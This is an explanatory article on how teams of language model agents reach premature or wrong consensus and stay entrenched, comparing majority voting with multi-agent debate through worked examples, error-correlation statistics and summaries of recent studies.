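# Entrenchment and premature consensus among teams of language model agents

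## What does it mean for a team of language model agents to agree too soon?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. An agent is such a model running in a loop, with instructions and often with tools such as a web search or a code editor. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), divides each pass through the loop into planning how to make progress on the task, acting, and observing the outcome. In many experiments on teams, the agents have no tools and just answer a question once per round.

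Developers put several agents on one job because dividing a long task may make it go faster, and because one agent may catch another's mistake. But a team can also reach premature consensus, which means settling on an answer before weighing the available evidence or the objections to it. It can also become entrenched, which means keeping to an answer, a plan or a course of action after evidence against it has appeared. Research on human organisations has older names for similar problems. Groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, is a cohesive group's pursuit of agreement at the expense of realistic appraisal. Escalation of commitment is putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what people have already invested in it.

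### How the teams work

A small arithmetic problem shows how each kind of team works. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595. The problem comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), where one agent also subtracted 35 from the emeralds and got 560. Suppose five agents receive the problem, three make this slip, and the other two answer 595.

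In the simplest kind of team, each agent answers the question without communicating with the others, and a program then returns the most common answer. This is a majority vote, although the winner may have well under half the votes when there are many different answers. Here the team returns 560, by three votes to two. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) popularised the method with a single model sampled 40 times per question. The 2025 launch version of Bugbot, a code review tool from the software company Cursor, also used a vote. According to Cursor's description, which a user quotes in the forum post *Bug bot efficiency*, the tool made eight parallel passes over a change, with the parts in random order each time, and discarded any bug that only one pass had found. Microsoft's Copilot has a feature called Model Council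 that uses parallel answers without a vote. A GPT agent and a Claude agent research the same question at the same time, and the user gets both reports with a summary of where they agree and differ.

Multi-agent debate also starts with separate answers. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning and is told to update its own response in light of them. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree, and if they still differ at the end, a vote can decide the answer. Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds. They noticed that the agents were "relatively 'agreeable'" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the reason. Commercial products from xAI use something close to debate. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* quotes the company's description of its 2025 Grok 4 Heavy as several independent agents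 that work in parallel and then cross-evaluate their outputs. xAI's documentation page *Multi Agent* describes teams of 4 or 16 agents for the later Grok 4.20, which discuss the user's query before a leader agent writes the answer. By default the user sees only the leader's tool calls and final response, and so can't tell from that response whether the agents were unanimous or divided.

A leader of this sort is a senior agent, meaning one that assigns work to others or turns their reports into the final result. Usually it divides the job among subagents, reads their reports and writes the result itself. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes this arrangement in the coding tool Claude Code, where the main agent edits files and runs commands, and sends subagents to search a large body of code or look into side questions. Each subagent works from its own separate text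 and returns only a summary of its findings. Anthropic's Research feature is similar. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one agent plans the research and creates others that search in parallel.

In the gem problem, a senior agent would receive five reports. It could accept the majority answer of 560, or redo the sum and side with the two subagents that reported 595. It could also work from a summary in which 595 no longer appears. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the designer chooses whether a senior agent may overrule its subagents and what rule determines when to stop. The paper classifies teams by who can send messages to whom, and includes a hybrid in which subagents report to a senior agent and also talk to one another. Real products often mix these forms.

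### From three against two to five against none

Now let the five agents debate. They go through two rounds of reading and revising, with this result:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 560 | 560 | 560 | 595 | 595 |
| After one round | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 | 595 |
| After two rounds | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 |

The team has reached a wrong consensus, meaning unanimous agreement on an incorrect answer. D and E each made a harmful revision, a change from a right answer to a wrong one. The reverse is a beneficial revision, which could have happened here if D and E had pointed out the slip and the other three had corrected it. Agents also switch from one wrong answer to another. In an example from Du and colleagues, an agent first answered 225, changed to 560 after reading a correct solution, and reached the correct answer,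 595, only in the next round.

D may have conformed, but the table alone can't show it. Models give varying answers to the same question, and an agent that is only asked to think again will sometimes change its answer without seeing any other agent's. Conformity is change that happens because others hold a different answer, beyond what reconsidering alone would produce. If D would have dropped 595 anyway, its revision was harmful but wasn't conformity.

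D might answer differently if the other agents could not see its answer. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask each agent the question a second time in every round, in a separate query, and tell it that nobody will see the answer. If D gives the team the majority's answer, 560, but answers 595 in private, that is withholding. If D's private answer has also moved to 560, that is internalisation. (Their withholding rate counts both cases, because it compares an agent's public answer with its private answer from the round before.) The terms describe only whether the two outputs match, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that the private answer is what a model believes.

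The team in the table would have given the same wrong answer, 560, if it had voted before the debate. But the debate removed a sign that something might be wrong, because it turned a three-to-two split into a unanimous vote. The split would have given a person or a senior agent a reason to check the sum. Losing that warning matters most when a system acts as soon as its agents agree, a rule that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) call consensus stopping in *From Debate to Decision*. In their tests with a team of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to nearly a quarter of the questions they had at first disputed.

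### Shared errors, spreading errors and plans that outlive the evidence

The table shows two separate failures that people who write about agent teams often conflate. First, A, B and C made the same mistake before any discussion. The likely cause is error correlation, which is how far two agents err on the same questions and in the same direction. We would expect a lot of it in a homogeneous team, built from copies of one model, and less in a heterogeneous team, built from different models, though how much less has to be measured. Second, the error spread from three agents to five through discussion. A team that only votes can have the first failure but not the second.

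Entrenchment is a third problem, and it can only arise over time. Suppose the team is preparing an exhibition and has ordered 560 display boxes based on its answer. The next day, an agent reads the museum's inventory, which lists 595 gems. If the team attributes the difference to a clerical error and carries on, it is keeping its plan despite contrary evidence. This can happen even if the team's first answer was reasonable given what it knew, or if its members never influenced one another's answers. A single agent can do it too, but evidence is more easily lost in a team, since the agent that reads the inventory may not be the one that placed the order.

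Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar sequence when they classified more than 3,000 failed debates among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Individual reasoning errors were most common in the opening round, consensus errors rose once the agents had seen one another's answers, and in later rounds the typical problem was failing to correct earlier errors. The transcripts come from debates rather than long projects, so these later failures cover only part of what entrenchment means here.

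These failures can reinforce one another. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a model from the physics of magnets, in which the agents' individual biases and their tendency to conform combine to lock the group into a biased answer. In the gem example, the mistake that A, B and C shared created the majority to which D and E gave way. It still helps to distinguish the causes, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Forbidding the agents to talk would have kept D and E from giving way, but the vote would still have come out at 560.

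### When is agreement premature?

Agreement is still usually a reason for more confidence, and the majority vote depends on that. Wang, Wei and colleagues reasoned that correct lines of thought tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Voting raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

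How strongly agreement supports an answer depends on whether the agents reached it independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five agents are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If k agents favour an answer and 5 − k oppose it, the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3) raised to the power k − (5 − k), the difference in votes. A three-to-two majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent alone, because the two opposing votes cancel two of the three in favour. A four-to-one majority is right about 93% of the time, and a unanimous vote almost 99%. But if the two dissenters in a three-to-two split switch only to copy the majority, they add no evidence, so the unanimous answer still has a 70% chance of being right, although someone who saw only the final count and assumed the votes were independent would give it almost 99%.

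Discussion can also add evidence. An agent that switches because a colleague has pointed out a mistake in its sum is not copying, and Du and colleagues describe cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one. Some tasks require discussion. In a hidden profile task, group members can find the right answer only by combining facts that they hold separately. If one agent knew the number of diamonds, another how the number of rubies compared with it, and a third how the number of emeralds compared with the number of rubies, a vote on their first guesses would not give the right total of 595.

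So a team's agreement doesn't by itself show that it agreed too soon. A study first needs a known right answer, since five agents agreeing on 560 look just like five agents agreeing on 595. Even that shows only whether the consensus was wrong, which is different from whether it was premature. A team may stop before looking at an objection and happen to be right, or weigh everything it has and be wrong. Pitre and colleagues had a language model label debates without telling it how they ended, and it marked premature consensus in 71% of the failed debates but also in 20% of the successful ones.

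A study also needs to record the answers that the agents gave before they talked. Without the top row of the table, we couldn't distinguish this team from one in which all five agents had made the same mistake independently, and the two problems need different remedies. Researchers can also use the early answers to compare the team's final decision with a plain vote, which takes much less computation than a debate.

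The requirement that researchers have most often skipped is a control without peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) provides a good example. Five GPT-4o agents answered a question separately. Where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from its own first answer: with only a request to reconsider, with the other agents' answers in view, and with those answers plus the reasoning behind them. An agent counted as conforming only if it kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and switched to another agent's answer when it saw the others'. This strict test matters because 37% of the answers changed when agents reconsidered alone. On a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 16.7% of their answers when explicitly asked to reconsider and 8.8% when neutrally asked to answer again, so researchers who word the control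 and peer conditions differently may mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the peers.

Reading other agents' work also makes an agent's prompt longer and fills it with other material. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, therefore compared debates among small open models with two controls, one in which agents revised their answers alone and one in which they read reasoning that agents had written about unrelated problems. If agents abandon correct answers as often after reading about unrelated problems as they do in debate, the other agents' opinions did not cause the change.

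An answer key often can't help identify entrenchment, because many long tasks have no single right plan. For those tasks, researchers have to record when evidence against the plan reached the team and what the team did next. The control is a fresh agent that gets the same evidence but had no part in making the plan.

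## Do the members make the same mistakes before they talk?

The gem team's vote came out at 560 because three of its five agents had made the same slip before reading one another's answers. How often this happens depends on how accurate the agents are and how far their errors coincide. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out what happens when errors are independent. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two options in which every voter has the same probability p of being right. To find the chance that a majority of five is right, add the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes:

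10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time (0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168). If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone. Adding more voters pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100% in the first case and towards 0% in the second.

The 84% is an average over all possible splits, so it doesn't contradict the 70% given earlier for a three-to-two vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a larger example. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before the votes are counted, but only 84.5% if the vote is eight to six.

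*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, and each chooses between two options. Copies of a model can fail to be independent even if they never talk, because a question that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

### How correlation shrinks a team

Score an agent 1 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on each it gets right. The error correlation r between two agents is 0 if one agent's failures tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Averaging the scores of N independent agents divides the variance by N. If every pair has correlation r, the variance shrinks less, to p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. The effective number is the number of independent agents whose average would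 have this same variance:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. With five agents and r = 0.5, it gives 5/3, or about 1.7 independent agents. Adding members raises the effective number, but never above 1/r, which here is 2. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the accuracy of a majority vote by putting the effective number into a normal approximation of Condorcet's result. If the five agents are each right 70% of the time, the estimate is about 71%, one percentage point more than a single agent, compared with 84% if they were independent.

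In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (November 2026) measured how similar models' errors are on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions, all before any communication, and measured each error in orders of magnitude. Across questions, the errors of answers from different models correlated at 0.591. Thirty such answers are therefore worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model, whose errors correlated at 0.906, are worth about 1.10.

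Fortuna and Bertalanič found that most of the error in a model's answers to a question was its average error, which all its copies shared. After they subtracted this average, the copies' remaining errors were uncorrelated. Teams of thirty copies reduced a single agent's error by a median of 1.7%. Independent answers that were unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74–79%. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran with their extended reasoning modes off.

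### How often do different models fail together?

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can also check whether two models pick the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree most of the time just by being right. On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual rate was 60%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

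Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. Better models may be becoming more alike, or the questions they still miss may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. The models' training data may have included some of the outcomes, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty.

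Spiro's error measure inflates this figure, though. A forecast's error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every forecaster's error moves with the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering these questions.

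A benchmark on Colombian law shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate. In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. Weak members alone don't explain the vote's errors, because the models averaged about 75%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

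At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so 15 agents guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of them. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the collective "knows" the answer.

Models can also be wrong when they all agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Panels of human annotators were worth roughly twice as many independent votes as the panel of models, though this comparison somewhat favours the humans because the same annotators'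 majority vote defined the right answers.

Newer models share errors at least as much as older ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (September 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each judge was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. On a second dataset, where the three averaged 71% accuracy, the correlation was 0.60.

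*FinGREAT* (October 2026) includes Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which classified 483 financial passages with equal accuracy. Forty-three passages were misclassified by at least one of the two models, including 27 that both got wrong. Each model therefore made 35 errors. If their errors were independent, the models would share only about two or three.

| Study | Models | Error correlation | Number of agents | Effective number |
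|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different open-weight models, 3–72 billion parameters | 0.59 | 30 | 1.65 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 9 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.41 |
| *FinGREAT* | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 0.75 | 2 | 1.14 |

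The *FinGREAT* correlation and the effective numbers for that study and Spiro's were calculated from the published figures. The rows are only roughly comparable because the first two measure the size of an error and the others measure only whether an answer was wrong.

### Failing on the same question with different answers

The right answer can win a vote even when most agents get the question wrong. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out that this can happen on open-ended questions if the wrong answers scatter. For example, two correct agents out of five are enough if the other three each give a different answer. When there are only two options, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so a correct minority loses.

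Team members are least likely to all make the same mistake in competition mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 attempted 60 problems from the American AIME contest. Their most common answer was right on 70% of one year's problems and 43% of the next year's, but all four models never gave the same wrong answer. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all four gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions.

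A low average correlation also doesn't guarantee that someone in the team will be right. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors. All three could fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together, and measures this for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Some of those failures may come from the grading or the test settings, since Chen's best model scored only 83.6% on this benchmark, while Liu's older models scored above 95% by voting.

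Chen also asked the models 79 graduate-level science questions, both as multiple choice and without answer options. At least one model got each question right in the multiple-choice format, but all the models failed the same ten questions without options. Multiple choice can therefore hide a gap in knowledge that all the models share, because one of them will often guess correctly.

### Why do the errors coincide?

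Some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the chance rates in Kim and colleagues' study treat them all as equally attractive. Models with nothing else in common could therefore agree more often than chance because they chose the same tempting option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by taking each pair among 38 models and using the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted models in general. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than expected. But the calculation uses each model's overall error rate, so part of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

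Two studies tried to remove the effect of difficulty. Kohli grouped questions by how much human annotators had disagreed on them, then simulated independent votes within each group. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 13.5% with finer groups. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small open models did. Controlling for it hardly changed the correlation among frontier models on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Neither method would identify questions that are hard only for frontier models.

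A flawed answer key makes good models appear to share the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three other models all answered D to a science question whose listed answer was B. Manrique and colleagues found a legal question with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". But flawed keys can't explain most of the Fermi result. An audit flagged 5.5% of those questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

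The evidence that wrong labels in the answer key don't explain the correlation between judges' errors is weaker for frontier models. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and the correlation barely changed, but their judges were small models that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. If a judge disagrees with the key on only 8% of pairs, and 4% of the key's labels are wrong, those labels could account for half of the judge's apparent errors, and other accurate judges would share them.

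Models can also lack the same information. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another was about a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Adding models that also lack these documents wouldn't help.

That leaves what the models have in common from their development. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures, but tests none of them. The name of the developer turns out to be a poor guide. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. (Whether teams should mix models anyway is a later question, since accuracy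 matters too.)

Only a little research has directly tested the effect of shared methods. When Kohli told the nine models to reason step by step, their error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46, while rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on preference judgements with the same reinforcement learning method, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This kind of training therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce the frontier models' shared errors, although a light adjustment to a small model is very different from how companies train frontier models. None of these studies directly tests the effect of training data by training otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text.

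## Does discussion correct errors or spread them?

Two of the gem team's five agents had the right total before the debate began. Discussion could have spread it to the other three, and early research suggested that debates usually work this way. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate was more accurate than both a single agent and a majority vote.

But a debate uses far more computation than a single answer, and a developer could use the same computation for extra votes. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a debate. Suppose five agents answer, read one another's answers and answer once more, which takes ten calls to the model. If the question and instructions take as many tokens as a reply, reading the other agents' replies uses as many tokens as ten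 separate answers. This short debate therefore uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

Debate had less of an advantage over a single model when researchers let that model answer repeatedly. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, debate beat repeated sampling in only 21% of the comparisons that Smit and colleagues published in 2024. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also pooled nine studies of multi-agent systems, not all of them debates. Teams beat one agent answering once in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against a baseline that sampled several answers. Against baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Estornell and Liu reported in 2024 that debates among similar models tend to converge on the majority's answer even when it is a common misconception.

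Some of the early gains may also have come from how answers were scored. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave school mathematics problems to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and extracted the final answers in two ways. With the method from Du and colleagues' study, debate scored 75.3% and a vote 67.0%. When the agents had to put their final answer in a fixed format, which made it easier to extract, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

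### Why the expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws an answer from them.) The agent's "belief" in the right answer is the share of weight on it. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

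Suppose that five identical agents start the gem problem with a weight of 6 on the right answer, 595, and 4 on the wrong one, 560. Each has a belief of 60% in 595. If three of them answer 595 and two answer 560, the weights become 6 + 3 = 9 and 4 + 2 = 6, and the belief is still 60%. If only two do, as in the gem team, the weights become 8 and 7, and the belief falls to 53.3%. These are all the possibilities:

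| Agents that answer 595 | Probability | New belief in 595 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 73.3% |

The expected new belief, meaning the probability-weighted average of the possible new beliefs, is exactly 60%, the same as the starting belief. This holds for any starting belief. If the total weight is W, the belief is p and there are N agents, then on average Np of them give the right answer, and the expected new belief is (Wp + Np)/(W + N), which equals p. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. The same calculation applies in every later round, so the expected belief after ten rounds is the same as before the first.

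Individual debates do shift toward one answer or the other. A lucky early majority for 595 adds weight to that answer and makes the next majority for it more likely, and an unlucky early majority for 560 does the same for 560. The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

Discussion can change the accuracy of the team's vote even when belief stays constant. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 67.5% of the time after one exchange. Discussion makes the agents' errors correlated because they all update on the same five answers, and an unlucky round misleads all of them at once.

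### What the proof assumes

The proof's main assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A wrong answer counts as much as a right one, and an agent that explains an error has no more influence than one that repeats it. The proof therefore shows that counting answers can't be expected to improve on the agents' initial beliefs, but it leaves open whether exchanging arguments can.

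The proof also requires each agent to read answers from agents whose beliefs, on average, match its own. This is true if the agents are identical and all read one another's answers. It can fail if each agent reads only its neighbours in a chain or ring, or if the team mixes different models. In a mixed team where all agents read one another's answers, the team's average belief is still a martingale as long as each agent has the same total weight.

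*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale proof with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial majority vote under certain conditions. Hu and colleagues instead assume that an agent's response depends on a hidden concept, which it infers from the question and the discussion. A message can therefore change how the agent understands the problem as well as how many votes it has seen for each answer.

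Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias towards the truth would help. They used the answer key to make each agent keep a right answer once it had reached one. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B teams answered 68.3% of formal logic questions correctly, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, so they also tested two practical versions, in which agents favoured the previous round's majority. Averaged over seven benchmarks, these versions scored about 76% after two rounds, better than the ordinary debate's 73% but no better than the 76.9% from voting without debate.

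### How well do the experiments fit?

In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B and up to five rounds of debate. A single Qwen agent averaged 72.1% over the seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 73.8% and a majority vote 76.9%. For Llama the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

These averages combine tasks with very different results. When all the Qwen agents read one another's answers for two rounds, debate equalled or beat the vote on five of the seven benchmarks. The vote had the higher average because it did better on school mathematics and on arithmetic, where it scored 99% and debate scored 76%. With Llama agents, debate scored lower than the vote on five benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-32B or GPT-4, voting and this form of debate usually scored within about a point of each other.

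Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents, which should stay roughly constant if belief is a martingale. For Qwen, it was nearly flat between the first and fifth rounds on most benchmarks, but on formal logic it fell steadily from 49.4% to 40.5%, which the martingale model doesn't predict. The measurements also seem to start after the first exchange, when most of the change may happen. Single Qwen agents averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, but agents in the first round of debate averaged only 54.0%.

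The proof gives a good reason not to expect discussion to help automatically, but discussion sometimes makes real agents less accurate, and the proof's model can't explain why.

### When agents abandon right answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether debate makes teams less accurate. They formed ten different teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on the initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Across three tests, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons. All ten teams got worse on commonsense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on school mathematics. Overall, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Telling them that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't noticeably reduce the harmful changes.

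Discussion reduced accuracy most for the weaker models. A team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on the general knowledge test. The score for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the models, changed by less than one point on every task, well within the margin of error. One team, with one agent from each model, improved by 5.6 points on the knowledge test.

Discussion can lower a team's accuracy even if each agent is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time before discussion, then correct 20% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones. Because they start with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, they gain 4 percentage points but lose 8, and accuracy falls to 76%.

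Wynn and colleagues had no control in which agents reconsidered alone, so their counts include changes that agents would have made without any peers.

### What agents do without their peers

The experiment by Hao and colleagues with five GPT-4o agents included a control in which the agents reconsidered their answers alone. In this control, 37% of the answers to disputed questions changed and 3,277 stayed the same. When the same agents saw the others' answers but not their reasoning, they switched to a peer's answer in 960 of those 3,277 cases (29.3%).

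This is good evidence of peer influence, but the influence wasn't mostly harmful. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Of the agents whose stable answer was wrong, 49% had no peer from whom they could learn the right one. When at least one peer was right, agents with wrong answers switched to the right one 33% of the time. Agents with right answers switched to a wrong one 24% of the time, after an adjustment for how many peers shared the agent's first answer.

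However, discussion didn't improve the team's vote any more than self-reflection did. Across all 4,900 questions, including those on which the agents had agreed, the initial vote was right 76.2% of the time. This rose to 77.35% both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they read one another's full reasoning. Discussion got 107 questions right that self-reflection got wrong, and got 107 wrong that self-reflection got right, while using 57% more tokens. Individual agents did become more accurate on the disputed questions, from 42.2% to 45.9%, but the votes they changed didn't produce more correct majorities.

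These rates shouldn't be applied to other models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found a clearer disadvantage for debate among small models. Each team had ten copies of one model, which answered independently and then revised their answers over two more rounds. In a debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning. The table compares the team's final vote after debate with its final vote under two controls, self-correction and reading about unrelated problems.

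| Test | Model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard knowledge and logic questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

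Debate scored below self-correction in every row. In the four rows for Qwen and Ministral, it was significantly worse than the better of the two controls. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because the agents had to read so much.

Reading solutions to unrelated problems lowered Ministral's arithmetic accuracy by 17 points compared with self-correction, and debate lowered it by another 10.6. Much of the apparent harm from other agents' answers could therefore come from the extra text in the prompt. Extra text can't fully explain Qwen's results, because Qwen did better on arithmetic after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about the one it was solving. But the unrelated texts were coherent solutions, so they may have helped by showing useful ways to calculate.

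Ministral's arithmetic results also show that a team can lose correct answers during debate. In 100 of 300 attempts, self-correction reached the right answer and debate did not. In 96 of those 100, at least one agent had the right answer before the debate. In 56, a majority did, so a vote at the start would have been right.

Debate still made the teams look more certain. On the knowledge and logic questions, 90.1% of Qwen agents agreed with their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, although the debating teams were six points less accurate.

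Some of the harm in such experiments is an artefact of the test settings. Bertalanič and Fortuna at first limited replies on the knowledge questions to 350 tokens. By the last round of debate, 82% of Ministral's replies contained no readable final answer, because the agents had run out of space while discussing their peers' reasoning. Debate trailed self-correction by 26 points with this limit, but by only 3.3 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Choi and colleagues used a limit of 512 tokens, which may be one reason their Qwen agents did much worse at arithmetic once they started reading one another's answers.

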